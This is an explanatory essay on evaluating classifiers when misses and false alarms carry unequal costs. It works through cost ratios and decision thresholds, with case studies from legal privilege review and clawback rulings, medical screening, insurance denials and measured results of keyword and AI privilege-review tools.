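# When One Kind of Error Costs Far More: Evaluating and Training AI for Unequal Error Costs

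## What does it mean for errors in one task to have unequal costs?

Many of the jobs people now give AI systems amount to sorting items into two groups. Software helps decide which documents a lawyer may hand to an opponent, which patients can wait, or which camera images show a gun. Any person or system doing the sorting will sometimes put items from each group into the other, and the two kinds of mistake seldom do equal damage.

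Suppose one party in a lawsuit must give its opponent a set of 100,000 documents but has a legal right to withhold the 1,000 that are privileged. Privileged documents are confidential communications between lawyer and client or, loosely, lawyers' own working papers. Three reviewers, who could be people or AI systems, each decide which documents to withhold. Reviewer A hands over 50 privileged documents and wrongly withholds 950 harmless ones. Reviewer B hands over 500 privileged documents and wrongly withholds 500 harmless ones. Reviewer C hands over everything.

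| Reviewer | Misses (privileged, handed over) | False alarms (harmless, withheld) | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 950 | 99% | 95% | 50% |
| B | 500 | 500 | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 1,000 | 0 | 99% | 0% | undefined (nothing withheld) |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. Each reviewer makes 1,000 wrong decisions in 100,000, so all three score 99%, including the one who does no work.

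A miss, or false negative, is an item that the reviewer should have caught but passed as harmless. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless item that the reviewer flags, withholds or escalates. The base rate is the share of items that belong to the class the reviewer is looking for. Here it is 1%, so treating every document as harmless is right 99% of the time, which explains C's respectable score.

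*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) lists more than twenty ways to reduce such counts to a single number. Two of the simplest are recall and precision. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of the privileged documents that the reviewer catches, which for A is 950 out of 1,000. Precision is the share of the withheld documents that are privileged. A withholds 1,900 documents, of which 950 are privileged, so its precision is 50%. B has the same precision, so of these two measures only recall distinguishes the reviewers. But a reviewer could score 100% on recall simply by withholding all 100,000 documents.

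None of these measures contains a price. Accuracy comes closest to implying one, because it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The cost ratio drops that assumption: it is how many times worse one miss is than one false alarm. Expected cost then combines price with frequency:

expected cost = (misses × cost of one miss) + (false alarms × cost of one false alarm)

At a cost ratio of 1, the three reviewers tie, as they do on accuracy, and at any higher ratio A has the lowest cost. The "cost of one miss" is the cost of missing an item minus the cost of catching it, since a correct decision may also have a cost. These costs need not be financial. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives wasted time and the severity of an illness as other examples.

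A more accurate classifier can have a higher total error cost, as a small example from Lombardo and colleagues shows. Among 100 items, 20 belong to the class of interest, and a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. One classifier flags nothing, so it misses all 20 and is 80% accurate. A second misses 5 items and raises 30 false alarms, so it is 65% accurate. If a false alarm costs 1, the first classifier's errors cost 180 and the second's cost 75.

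The formula uses one average cost for every miss, but some misses cost more than others. One privileged memo may set out the whole defence, while another confirms a lunch appointment. Lombardo and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating a firm that predicts which customers will leave. Average costs ranked the classifiers well until a very small group, around 2% of customers or fewer, brought in more than about 60% of the revenue. Beyond that point, the number of errors was a poor guide to their cost, which depended on whether the classifier got the few big customers right.

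Most AI classifiers produce a probability, in this case the probability that a document is privileged, and somebody chooses the threshold above which the system flags the document. The cost ratio determines the best threshold. Suppose a document has probability *p* of being privileged, and a miss costs *r* times as much as a false alarm. Handing the document over then costs *p* × *r* on average, and withholding it costs 1 − *p*, so withholding costs less on average once *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). With equal costs the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if a miss is nine times worse, and to 1% if a miss is 99 times worse, at which point the lawyer should withhold even documents that are very probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. The rule depends on calibration, which means that the stated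 probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the documents rated at 10% turn out to be privileged.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but the ratio between the two changes as the threshold moves. For *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, 21 Dutch radiologists scored mammograms for suspicion of cancer, and researchers later checked 40,829 screening records, which included 315 cancers. The programme had called back 2.33% of the women screened, and about one in four callbacks led to a cancer diagnosis. A stricter threshold would have missed a substantial number of those cancers, while a looser one would have added false alarms and found few more cancers.

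### Rare, expensive and irreversible errors

People who call an error serious may mean that it is rare, expensive or irreversible. An error can have any one of these properties without the other two.

Spam filters rarely misfile wanted mail, and when they do, the error usually does little harm and is easy to reverse. Van Allen (2015), in *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*, reported Google's figure that less than 0.05% of wanted mail ended up in the spam folder. The figure is old, but the mailbox owner can still correct the error by opening the folder and moving the message back. The harm is occasionally serious, as when someone misses a job offer.

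In health insurance, an expensive error can be both common and reversible. Under prior authorization, an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay, and a wrong denial is a false alarm because it flags a justified request as unjustified. Medicare Advantage is the privately run form of US public insurance for older people. Its insurers received nearly 53 million such requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* from KFF, a US health-policy research organisation. Only 11.5% of the denials were appealed, but 80.7% of those appeals succeeded, reversing about 380,000 denials. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* shows the same pattern in newer figures, with 12% of standard requests denied and 67% of appealed denials overturned.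 People probably appeal their strongest cases, so these success rates can't be applied to the denials that nobody appealed. Under traditional Medicare, the average payment is $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility and $43,000 for one in a long-term care hospital, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

Some irreversible errors are neither rare nor expensive. Laser weeders, for example, use cameras and AI to pick out weeds and burn their growing points, but they sometimes burn crops by mistake. Rutgers (2026), summarising trials by its own and Cornell's researchers, put crop injury at about 1% in peas and 2–3% in spinach and beets. The burn can't be undone, but a grower can easily bear the loss, and the laser-weeded spinach often grew larger than spinach treated with herbicide. Within a single task, one kind of error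 can be permanent while another can be corrected. The spraying robot in *BonnBot-I Plus* (2024) wrongly treated 23 crop plants, 4% of those it visited, and that treatment could not be reversed. It also left 273 of 1,038 weeds without proper treatment, but a farmer can deal with those on the next pass.

Irreversibility enters the formula for expected cost through the cost of each error, not as a separate term, because an error that someone can fix costs only the delay and the effort of fixing it. Rarity can describe either the error or the class. *Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020) treats unequal importance of errors and unequal class sizes as two different conditions, either of which can make overall accuracy a poor guide. Privileged documents are a rare class. Reviewer C misses every one of them, but these misses amount to only 1% of all the documents. Whether misses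 are the costly error, the kind that dominates the total cost of a task, depends on the cost of each error as well as on the rarity of the class.

### Which error is the costly one, and who pays for it

The question predates computing. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) recalled Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should require to convict. They wrote that whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one depends on the consequences, such as whether the punishment is "death or fine" and how dangerous released criminals are to the community. In their view, investigators could use mathematics to control the two risks, but had to decide for themselves how to balance them.

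In diagnosing severe disease, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm, because the patient may lose the best time for treatment. Feng and colleagues contrast this with spam filtering, where a false alarm is worse because losing a real message matters more than seeing an advertisement. In emergency care, the difference between the two errors can be large. *Costs of Transfer From Nontrauma to Trauma Centers* reports that nearly half of the patients whom hospitals transferred to trauma centres had only minor injuries, yet their care over 30 days cost just 6.5% more than that of similar patients who stayed in ordinary hospitals. A health system can afford many such unnecessary transfers to avoid leaving one badly injured patient in a hospital that isn't a trauma centre.

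A false alarm can also be frightening and dangerous. In October 2025 an AI gun detector called Omnilert flagged a bag of crisps that Taki Allen, a 16-year-old, was carrying outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. The Baltimore Banner reported that the school district's security office reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal still contacted the school's police officer, who called the county police. County officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. The operator spent a few moments looking at an image, while Allen bore nearly all of the cost. The school system in Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product but sends alerts only to its security team, which reviews them before involving the police, so a false alarm there should cost much less.

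People differ on how much worse one kind of error is than another. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 75 patients and 50 health professionals to choose between two versions of a bowel scan. The enhanced version would find one more cancer per 5,000 people screened but raise more false alarms. Each false alarm meant an unnecessary colonoscopy, with a 1 in 500 risk of perforating the bowel. The median professional accepted up to 1,250 extra false alarms to find the one extra cancer. The median patient accepted 4,250, the most that the experiment offered, and 27 of the 72 patients in the analysis chose the enhanced scan however many false alarms the experiment attached to it.

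These ratios are hard to take literally. About 1 in 500 people in the scenario had cancer, and the professionals' cost ratio of 1,250 puts the threshold for colonoscopy at a 1 in 1,251 chance of cancer. Even their answer therefore implies sending everyone straight to colonoscopy without a scan. How the question is framed clearly matters too. In *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, members of the public would accept only 205 extra false positives per life saved, although saving a life is a larger benefit than finding a cancer. The gap between patients and professionals is more believable than either group's number.

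Sometimes the party that makes the decision gains from the error. Hanson's November 2026 Newsweek report, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes a federal pilot in six US states where private companies review requests for more than a dozen procedures. The government invited the companies to use AI, and their pay depends on requests that do not end in a paid claim. A wrong denial may leave the patient without treatment, but it earns the company money for as long as it stands. The rules require a clinician to review every denial, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. That penalty can apply only when somebody appeals, and in Medicare Advantage about one denial in nine is appealed.

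An appeal lowers the cost of an error only for people who file it in time. Litigation has a similar remedy called clawback, a rule, agreement or court order that lets a party recover a privileged document it disclosed by mistake. Clawback can also protect the party from waiver, the loss of the privilege.

Law, medicine and security are the most useful cases to follow because the costs of errors differ so much between them. In security screening, real threats are so rare that false alarms can make up much of the total cost. In medicine, a miss can kill, while in legal privilege review, a court can sometimes undo part of the damage.

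## What happens when a privileged document is handed over by mistake?

Before a US civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a process called discovery. Privilege is one of the main grounds for refusing. Attorney-client privilege applies only to communications "made for the purpose of giving legal advice", under the definition the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington applied in *Frame-Wilson v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2025). A separate doctrine protects work product, which is material lawyers and their clients prepare because they expect litigation. Reviewers usually check documents for both at once.

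A lawyer's name on an email does not make it privileged. A message with both a legal and a business purpose is privileged only if the legal purpose is the primary one, so a reviewer can easily withhold a document that isn't privileged or hand over one that is. A court made Amazon produce an email chain in which in-house lawyers and other staff discussed how to respond to a New York Times article, even though it contained the words "seeking legal advice". Amazon also had to produce a business memo with a "Privileged & Confidential" footer, because the lawyer who edited it had mainly corrected its style and grammar.

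A party that hands over a privileged document generally waives the privilege, so the opponent can keep the document, question witnesses about it and use it as evidence. Under the strictest version of this rule, even an accidental disclosure waived the privilege. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) that the strict rule forced companies to spend heavily on review without preventing mistakes. In a case from the 1970s, IBM had 90 days to produce 17 million pages. It checked documents in several stages and posted a lawyer in the production room to catch any privileged ones that had been missed, but it still handed over 1,138 of them.

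The Chamber makes the old law sound more uniform than it was. By 1985 a federal court in New York was already weighing four factors, including the party's precautions and how quickly it had corrected the error. Courts that forgave some accidents still expected care. In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe*, decided in May 2008, the defendants had asked for a clawback agreement but dropped the idea when the judge gave them more time for review. They then searched their files with about 70 keywords and handed over 165 privileged documents. The Maryland federal court ruled that they had waived the privilege, because they could not justify their choice of keywords or show that they had sampled the documents the search had not flagged as privileged.

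### Rule 502 and the return procedure

Later in 2008, Congress added Rule 502 to the Federal Rules of Evidence. Four of its parts matter most here.

Part (a) limits how far a waiver spreads. Lawyers had feared that releasing one memo by mistake would waive the privilege for every other document on the same subject. Under *Rule 502. Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product; Limitations on Waiver* in the U.S. Code, a waiver extends to undisclosed documents only if it was intentional and those documents concern the same subject matter. Fairness must also require that the disclosed and undisclosed documents be considered together, as the law firm Phillips, Hunt & Walker explains in *Fed. R. Evid. 502*. The wider waiver therefore applies mostly to parties that reveal a helpful document and withhold related unhelpful ones. Bloomberg Law's *The Demise of Subject Matter Waiver*, written five years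 after the rule took effect, called it a remote risk that litigants usually bring on themselves.

Under part (b), the default rule for accidents, a disclosure in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency does not waive the privilege if the disclosure was inadvertent, the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it, and the holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. The holder has to prove all three, so a slow response is enough to lose the privilege. Under the older four-factor test, a court could weigh a slow response against excellent precautions, and the party might keep its privilege.

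Part (d) lets a federal court order in advance that disclosure in a case will not waive privilege, and the order also binds other federal and state courts. According to LCJ (2026), a group that campaigns for corporate defendants, the committee that drafted the rule wrote that such an order may provide for the return of documents "irrespective of the care taken by the disclosing party". A party with a well-drafted order should therefore never have to prove that its mistake was reasonable.

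Under part (e), the parties to a lawsuit may agree to return privileged documents, but the agreement binds only them unless a court makes it part of an order. The Evidence Rules Committee adopted this principle when it proposed the rule. A company that relies on a private agreement could recover a memo from one opponent, and a different opponent could still argue that the company had waived the privilege.

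A separate rule, Rule 26(b)(5)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, governs the return of the document. The party claiming privilege notifies the recipient and explains the basis for the claim. *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* then requires the recipient to "promptly return, sequester, or destroy" every copy and not to use the information until the claim is resolved. A recipient that has already passed the document on must take reasonable steps to get it back. This procedure does not settle whether the sender has waived the privilege, because Rule 502 governs that question.

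### A keyword rule that released 5,400 privileged documents

*United States of America v. Max McDermott* (Subramanian, 2026) applied part (b) to a very large mistake. Arena, a group of investment companies, lent McDermott $10 million in 2022. It came to believe that he had misused the money, sued him and reported him to federal prosecutors. In December 2024 it voluntarily gave the prosecutors about 22,000 documents. They indicted McDermott the following September and passed the documents on to him, as criminal procedure requires. When he wanted to use eleven of them in a civil case, the government told Arena, which claimed privilege over nine. Arena sent a clawback letter within 24 hours, and within three weeks it had found more than 5,400 privileged documents among those it had handed over.

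A single search instruction caused the disclosure. Arena had given its lawyers a good list of terms that suggest privilege, and an outside vendor searched for them. The lawyers then told the vendor to mark a document as non-privileged if it contained both one of those terms and one of seven names, including McDermott's and those of his lawyers. The reasoning was that messages between Arena and its opponent were not confidential, so Arena had no ground for withholding them. But Arena had been litigating against McDermott for over two years, so its own lawyers' emails mentioned him too. The released documents included roughly 1,900 communications between Arena and the outside law firm conducting the privilege review.

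Searching only the address fields of the emails would have avoided much of the damage. Maura Grossman, McDermott's expert witness, said the instruction inverted the usual method. A keyword rule that withholds too much produces false alarms, but Arena's rule released too much and so missed privileged documents. The law firm Steptoe (2026) notes that the rule might have been sensible as an intermediate step to pick out documents for a closer look.

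The lawyers' quality check should have exposed the problem. One of them asked for a sample of 50 documents marked non-privileged, but Arena never filed a statement from that lawyer confirming that anyone had read it. About 24% of the production was privileged, so a random sample of 50 would almost certainly have included some privileged documents, probably about 12. Grossman thought 2,400 documents a reasonable sample for a production of this size, which would have included nearly 600 privileged ones. Subramanian concluded that the reviewing lawyer had lacked proper training or supervision, or had not done the check at all. Arena had no deadline and no obligation to produce anything, so it could not blame time pressure.

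Arena pointed to sensible steps it had taken, such as hiring lawyers and a vendor and compiling the search terms. Subramanian replied that the steps must be reasonable as a whole, and compared Arena to a skydiver who checks the helmet, the harness and the weather but never checks that there is a parachute in the pack. He ruled that Arena had waived privilege in all of the roughly 5,400 documents. The software had followed the lawyers' instructions exactly, so the fault lay with a keyword rule and the people who wrote and supervised it, not with an AI model.

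The two sides also disagreed about how to measure the mistake. Arena said the privileged documents made up only 2.42% of everything it had collected, or 14.35% of the documents it had identified as relevant to the request. Subramanian held that the right denominator was the number of documents produced, which gave 24%. He also listed much lower ratios that other courts had counted against the producing party.

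| Case | Privileged material handed over | Share of production |
|---|---|---|
| *Amgen v. Hoechst Marion Roussel* (2000) | about 200 of 70,000 documents | 0.3% |
| *Marrero Hernandez v. Esso* (2006) | 2,000 of 400,000 pages | 0.5% |
| *In re Washington Prime Group* (2024) | 119 of 9,640 pages | 1.2% |
| *Kilopass v. Sidense* (2012) | more than 1 in 50 documents | over 2% |
| *Inhalation Plastics v. Medex* (2012) | 347 of about 7,500 pages | 4.6% |
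| *SEC v. Badian* (2009) | share only | a bit over 5% |
| *United States v. McDermott* (2026) | about 5,400 of 22,000 documents | 24% |

The court's choice makes sense, because a party could shrink Arena's preferred percentage by collecting more irrelevant files. Document reviewers call the courts' ratio the elusion rate, which is the share of items wrongly passed among all the items the reviewer let through. But this rate also depends on how many privileged documents the set contained. In the example with 1,000 privileged documents out of 100,000, Reviewer C hands over everything and has an elusion rate of 1%, lower than the rate in *Washington Prime*. Reviewer B misses half of the privileged documents and has a rate of about 0.5%. A low ratio is therefore weak evidence of a careful review, although a high one is strong evidence of a careless review. Subramanian used the ratio in roughly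 this way, as a sign of deeper failures rather than a test in itself.

### When a second review releases privileged documents

In two other disputes, involving Amazon and Uber, opponents complained that the company was withholding too much. In each case, the company reviewed its privilege claims again, released many documents, and later wanted some back.

Amazon produced almost 14 million documents, with the help of some 160 reviewers, in three related antitrust class actions in Seattle, according to Gibson Dunn's *New District Court Ruling Would Effectively Eliminate Clawbacks of Privileged Documents* (2025). The plaintiffs said Amazon had improperly withheld hundreds of thousands more. Over eight months, Amazon's lawyers re-reviewed about 100,000 of the withheld documents and released some of them. In February 2025 the plaintiffs cited three of the released documents in an important motion,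 and Amazon asked for them back within a week.

Judge John Chun refused Amazon's request in *De Coster v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2025), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington that covered all three class actions. Amazon had argued that its reviewers made mistakes while reading dense documents day after day. It said that in one case a consistency check had then copied one reviewer's error to the document's duplicates. The plaintiffs answered that Amazon had assured the court it was examining every document individually, with elaborate quality control. They also argued that Amazon had shown no technical glitch, so the releases looked like judgement calls.

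The dispute depended on the meaning of "inadvertent", which Rule 502 does not define. Some courts ask only whether the party meant to produce a privileged document. Others also consider the number of documents, the review procedure and the party's reaction afterwards. Chun took the narrower approach and found the production intentional. More than 200 lawyers had worked on the re-review, and Amazon had not explained how these mistakes happened. He contrasted this with a case in which Apple had re-reviewed 54,000 documents in a few weeks and the court let it recover several of them.

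Business groups and law firms criticized the ruling. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2025) argued that a tired reviewer who clicks "not privileged" on an obviously privileged document is a perfect example of inadvertence, because nobody intended to give up the privilege. King & Spalding's *Washington District Court Limits Litigants' Ability to Claw Back Privileged Documents* (2025) added that a review of this size will almost inevitably contain human errors.

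These objections have merit. Amazon's thoroughness should have helped it prove that it took reasonable steps, but it counted against the company on the question of inadvertence. Gibson Dunn goes too far, though, when it claims that the ruling would effectively eliminate clawback. Amazon had the burden of proof, and in its sworn statement about one of the documents it said little more than that someone had "inadvertently downgraded" it. A detailed account of how the mistake happened might have persuaded the judge. Still, Amazon lost a dispute over three documents out of millions, so even a tiny error rate does not guarantee that a party can recover what it released.

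Amazon also argued that it did not need part (b), because under an order the court approved in 2023, producing a document would not waive privilege. But a later order in the same cases expressly invoked part (b)'s protections, and Chun held that the later order governed documents that Amazon had reviewed before producing them. Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to intervene. Chun answered that request in *De Coster v. Amazon.com Inc* (2025), pointing out that Amazon had proposed clearer wording in another case a few months before agreeing to the disputed wording. The Ninth Circuit denied Amazon's request in June 2025 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025).

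Three months later, the same judge reached the opposite result for Amazon in a separate antitrust case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Amazon again wanted to recover documents it had released after a re-review. eDiscovery Today's *Two out of Three Clawback Requests Granted for Amazon* (2025) reports that Chun allowed it because the order in that case explicitly excluded the conditions of part (b). Amazon could not recover a different group of documents, which it had given the FTC before the lawsuit began, because the order did not cover them and Amazon had not argued that their disclosure was inadvertent. The wording of an order, agreed long before a mistake happens, can therefore determine whether a party gets its documents back.

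The Uber dispute tests whether a strong court order is enough to protect privileged documents. Passengers who say that drivers sexually assaulted them have filed many lawsuits against the company, and a federal court in San Francisco is handling them together. In April 2024 the court issued *Stipulated and Pretrial Order No. 14* (2024), under which producing privileged information "shall not be deemed a waiver". A party that discovers a mistake has 21 days to send a notice. The recipient must then set aside the document and any notes based on it, and can use the document only to contest the claim of privilege.

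Uber conceded during later disputes that it had marked many documents as privileged when they were not, according to Midpage's summary of *In re Uber* (2025). It reviewed its claims again and released documents, then tried to claw back 42 of them. The magistrate judge ruled that Uber had waived the right to recover documents it had first withheld and then released through the court's dispute process. She had overseen that process and refused to "have that process redone" because Uber should have taken care to make the right decisions at the outset. The district court let the ruling stand.

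Uber's supporters say this defeats the purpose of part (d), which was to stop judges from assessing a party's care after the event. LCJ adds that Uber produced 1.7 million documents relying on the order, and that the magistrate judge announced the waiver at a status conference without written arguments from either side. Another California judge shared the general concern in March 2026, when he rejected a proposed order that would have let the court examine whether a party's review was adequate. He wrote that such a clause "largely saps the 502(d) order of any value", and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce quotes this passage in support of Uber.

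The argument against Uber is that the releases should be final. They resulted from months of challenges by the plaintiffs, who would have to fight over the same documents twice if Uber could reverse them later. The text of the order partly supports each side. It does not prevent a party from "intentionally and voluntarily waiving" privilege, which could describe a considered decision to release a document. But it provides that a party that drops a privilege claim produces the document "in accordance with this Order", which suggests that the protection against waiver still applies. On the text alone, Uber seems to have the better case.

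At least one judge was unconvinced when the Ninth Circuit heard the case in October 2026. "At a certain point, we have to say stop, put your pencils down," the judge told Uber's lawyer, according to Law360's *'Lessons Learned': 9th Circ. Judge Doubts Uber Clawback Bid*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

### The cost of withholding too much

Withholding every doubtful document would reduce misses, but each withheld document creates work. Under Rule 26(b)(5)(A), a party that withholds a document must claim the privilege expressly and describe the document well enough for the other side to assess the claim. Lawyers usually do this in a table called a privilege log. The order in the Uber litigation generally requires the log within 30 days of each production, with each document's authors, recipients and date, and the factual basis for the claim. Reviewer A, who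 wrongly withholds 950 documents, might have to write an entry for each, and the opponent could challenge every one.

If a judge examines the challenged documents and finds that many were wrongly withheld, the party that withheld them can lose credibility. In the Amazon class actions, the plaintiffs chose 100 withheld documents for Judge Chun to inspect, and Amazon agreed to produce 15 of them before he ruled. He ordered Amazon to produce 54 of the remaining 85 in full or in part. The plaintiffs presumably picked the weakest claims, so these figures do not give the error rate of the whole log. The results were still bad enough that he proposed sending future disputes to a paid outside examiner, with each side paying according to how often it lost, so that a party that won 70% of the disputes would pay 30% of the cost.

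A party can even lose protection by keeping a careless log. Amazon's log claimed work-product protection for only five of the documents in that sample. When the company later tried to claim it for dozens more, Chun ruled that it had waived protection for all but the original five.

Sanctions can cost more than the extra review. The FTC accused Amazon of systematically abusing privilege claims in another lawsuit, over Prime subscriptions. In June 2025 Chun, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2025), gave the FTC 90 more days of discovery and awarded it legal fees for the additional work. He also barred Amazon from using documents it had produced after 19 March to support its own case without the court's permission. He did not decide whether Amazon had acted in bad faith.

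Courts do not always go that far. The judge in the Uber litigation was concerned about excessive privilege claims but denied the plaintiffs' request for sanctions, Midpage reports. In September 2026 a California judge ordered Meta to re-review 300 privilege claims in litigation over social media addiction. According to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, the plaintiffs had alleged a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation lawyers use in privilege logs.

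A single false alarm in privilege review usually does little harm, but the harm can grow faster than the number of false alarms. An opponent may ignore a few doubtful entries in a log, but thousands can lead to a re-review, a delay and a fight over sanctions. A policy of withholding everything doubtful can also cause the disclosures it was meant to prevent. Amazon and Uber both released privileged documents while correcting earlier false alarms.

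### How clawback changes the price of a miss

The harm from a miss is uncertain because the party may be able to claw the document back. If a court finds waiver, the party loses the privilege in the document. If the court orders its return, the party still pays for the dispute, and the opposing lawyers may already have read the document. They can't use a returned document as evidence, but what they learned from it may still influence the questions they ask or the settlement they demand.

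Suppose, using invented figures, that a miss does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms if the party loses the privilege and 200 if it recovers the document. If courts find waiver in 10% of cases, the average harm from a miss is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 200, or 280 false alarms. The threshold for withholding a document then rises from a probability of about 0.1% without clawback to about 0.36%. If courts find waiver half the time, the average harm is 600 false alarms and the threshold is about 0.17%. Clawback makes a miss considerably less harmful in both cases, but the threshold stays well below 1%.

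The chance of waiver also depends on the whole review, not just the individual document. Arena's one bad instruction released thousands of documents and led the judge to find its precautions unreasonable, so it lost the privilege in all of them. A party that makes a few scattered mistakes will usually have a better argument under part (b). Two reviews with the same average error rate can therefore carry quite different risks if one of them, whether by keyword search or by AI, tends to repeat the same mistake.

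Clawback also only helps a party that discovers its mistake. Arena and Amazon both learned of theirs when an opponent wanted to use the documents in court. By then the opponent had read them and decided they were useful.

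## How well does AI find privileged documents, and how is it checked?

A large lawsuit can involve millions of documents, so lawyers rarely read every one for privilege. They use software to flag documents that might be privileged and then read those. Any document the software doesn't flag may go to the opponent without a lawyer checking it for privilege.

The oldest method is a keyword list. Lawyers list the names and email addresses of the client's lawyers, the domains of its law firms, and words such as "attorney" or "privileged", and the software returns every document that contains any of them. Keeling, Huber-Fliflet and colleagues studied the lists from three legal matters, and the longest list had 7,140 terms. Such lists produce many false alarms, because a search for "priv*" also finds "private" and a search for a lawyer called Smith finds every other Smith. They also miss whatever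 the lawyers forgot to include. *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* (Gronvall, Keeling and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which lawyers left one law firm off a carefully checked list. A classifier later found more than 100 privileged documents that the list had missed.

That classifier uses technology-assisted review. Lawyers mark a sample of documents as privileged or not, and an algorithm learns which features distinguish the two groups. It then scores every other document by how likely it is to be privileged, and lawyers read the highest-scoring ones. In a newer version, the software keeps learning from the lawyers' decisions as they read.

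A language model doesn't need marked examples. Lawyers write instructions much like those they would give a junior reviewer, test them on a sample, correct them and run the model on the whole collection. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (2026), the model also explains each decision, which helps lawyers see why it made a mistake.

Some privilege tools rely on information about people instead of a written prompt. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes using one of them, Relativity's aiR for Privilege, on roughly 500,000 documents in an antitrust case. A lawyer first spent almost two weeks identifying which law firms, lawyers and outside parties were on the client's side, because including an adviser on an email can make it privileged, while including an outsider can destroy that privilege. The tool then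 sorted the documents into categories, including one for emails to or from a lawyer that contained no apparent legal advice and one for borderline cases. Lawyers checked samples and read the doubtful categories more closely.

### Why privilege is hard to judge

A document's relevance to a lawsuit depends mostly on its subject, but privilege also depends on who wrote the document, in what role and for what purpose. Keeling and colleagues point out that two emails can have almost identical wording, and only the one addressed to a lawyer may be privileged. The privileged part can also be very short, which *CNN Application in Detection of Privileged Documents in Legal Document Review* (2021) gives as the reason older text classifiers did little better than keywords.

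In the three legal matters, whether a document was privileged depended heavily on who was involved. Documents containing the email domain of an outside law firm were privileged 81% to 93% of the time. For the company's most senior in-house lawyer, the figure was only 44% to 47% in the two matters with data, probably because senior lawyers also give business advice. In one matter, the word "legal" was mostly a sign that a lawyer was involved. Of the documents containing it, 29% were privileged, but this fell to 4% once the researchers removed communications with lawyers.

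Lawyers often disagree about whether a document is privileged. In 2010 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of tests of search technology, included a privilege task using emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2010) report in *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* that professional reviewers judged 703 messages twice and reached the same decision on 87% of them. Most of that agreement was on messages that were plainly not privileged. Of the 146 messages judged privileged at least once, only 55 (38%) were judged privileged both times.

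The same measure gave 31%, 55% and 61% for the three relevance questions in the exercise, so these results don't show that reviewers disagree more about privilege than about relevance. The results may also understate disagreement between firms, since the same firm made both decisions on each message.

Senior lawyers also disagree about which documents are privileged. Vinjumur (2018), in *Predictive Coding Techniques with Manual Review to Identify Privileged Documents in E-Discovery*, asked two senior lawyers to review Enron emails. Of the 89 emails that both decided on, they agreed that 15 were privileged and disagreed about 12. Measured against the first lawyer's decisions, the second had a recall of 75% and a precision of 68%. The sample is small, but it suggests that software with 75% recall could be doing about as well as a senior lawyer.

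### Measured results on privilege

Two teams entered the 2010 privilege task, each combining people and software. They searched 455,449 messages, and the organisers estimated that about 20,000 of these were privileged. The best recall was 71.5%, with a precision of 26%, from a search that deliberately included anything potentially privileged. A narrower search by the same team had a recall of 27% and a precision of 40%. The other team found 7% of the privileged messages. Eight years later, Vinjumur wrote that this was still the only privilege test in which different teams had worked on the same documents.

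In a larger test on the three real matters, Keeling and colleagues compared each keyword list with a classifier trained on 5,000 documents, using the lawyers' decisions in the original case as the correct answers.

| Matter | Documents | Privileged | Keyword recall | Keyword precision | Classifier precision at the same recall | Privileged documents the keywords missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
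| A | 360,531 | 46,756 | 93.8% | 22.7% | 30.1% | 2,909 |
| B | 397,289 | 14,326 | 94.7% | 3.7% | 4.4% | 755 |
| C | 8,715,165 | 536,788 | 94.7% | 20.4% | 17.4% | 28,239 |

The list in matter B had a recall of about 95%, but it flagged 93% of all the documents, so it saved the lawyers almost no reading. In matter C, recall was also about 95%, and the missed 5% amounted to more than 28,000 privileged documents. The true number could be higher, because these figures count any privileged document that the original lawyers overlooked as harmless.

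Neither keyword search nor the classifier was consistently better, but they made different mistakes. In matter C, Gronvall and colleagues found that a classifier could identify 11,090 of the privileged documents that contained no keyword. This would have raised recall from 94.7% to 96.8%, but lawyers would have had to read another 89,687 documents to find them.

Gronvall and colleagues also say that lawyers are reluctant to accept less than 100% recall for privilege. Several courts have accepted 75% for relevance. In the example of 100,000 documents, 75% recall on privilege would mean handing 250 privileged documents to the opponent, so a tool that is good enough for relevance may fall far short for privilege.

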